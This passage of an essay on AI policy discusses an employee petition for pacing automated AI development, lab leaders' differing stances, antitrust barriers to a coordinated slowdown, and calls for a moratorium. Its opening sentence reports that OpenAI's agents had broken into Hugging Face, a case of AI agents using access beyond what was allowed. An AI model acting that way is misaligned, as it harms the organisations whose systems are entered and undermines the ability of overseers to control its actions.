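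The petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The 1,224 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a mood of agreement that a slowdown might be needed soon, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

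OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Support was thinner elsewhere. About 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed by that first evening, and Musk's company was notably absent. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that if experts were arguing over whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent chance of disaster or one above 90 percent, the bridge would close immediately. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but he thinks stronger language would have lost signatures, and he is probably right. A petition for a pause would have conveyed more of the danger, but it would have been weaker evidence of what AI companies can agree on.

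In September the heads of the companies, though not all of them, moved from preparing for a slowdown to wanting one. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control the oversight. His AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, was wary of "imposing things on everybody else" and preferred enforceable standards. If Zuckerberg keeps Meta out, a voluntary deal would lack one of the richest competitors, and the others would have to decide whether they could accept its absence.

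Antitrust law is another obstacle. Amodei wanted the government to protect a deal from antitrust law, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

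Altman is right about most safety work, since a company can test its own models or delay its own launch without asking anyone. A shared speed limit is different because it requires competitors to coordinate. American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement to find collusion, and several executives publicly favouring the same idea doesn't prove one. But the conditional promise, the most useful tool for cooperation, looks a lot like an offer to a competitor. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to propose a truce in a price war. Good intentions might not help either, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public and left it to Congress to decide where competition is harmful.

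Antitrust law gives the companies a good excuse for not having a deal already. They need a law that sets the limit, because companies that obey it aren't conspiring with each other. A company that says it would slow down if the others did should therefore be lobbying hard for such a law, and the public can check whether it is.

Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would be to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, although he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. As of early December 2026, only the easiest looks close.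 China and America have agreed to talk, but Trump still opposes slowing down. A binding speed limit on American companies alone would probably require a change of mind in the White House or another accident.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation isn't enough and called for "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". No government is offering one, so it is fair to call his proposal unrealistic for now. But he can't fairly be accused of asking careful companies to keep their hands clean while careless ones go ahead, because his moratorium would stop both.
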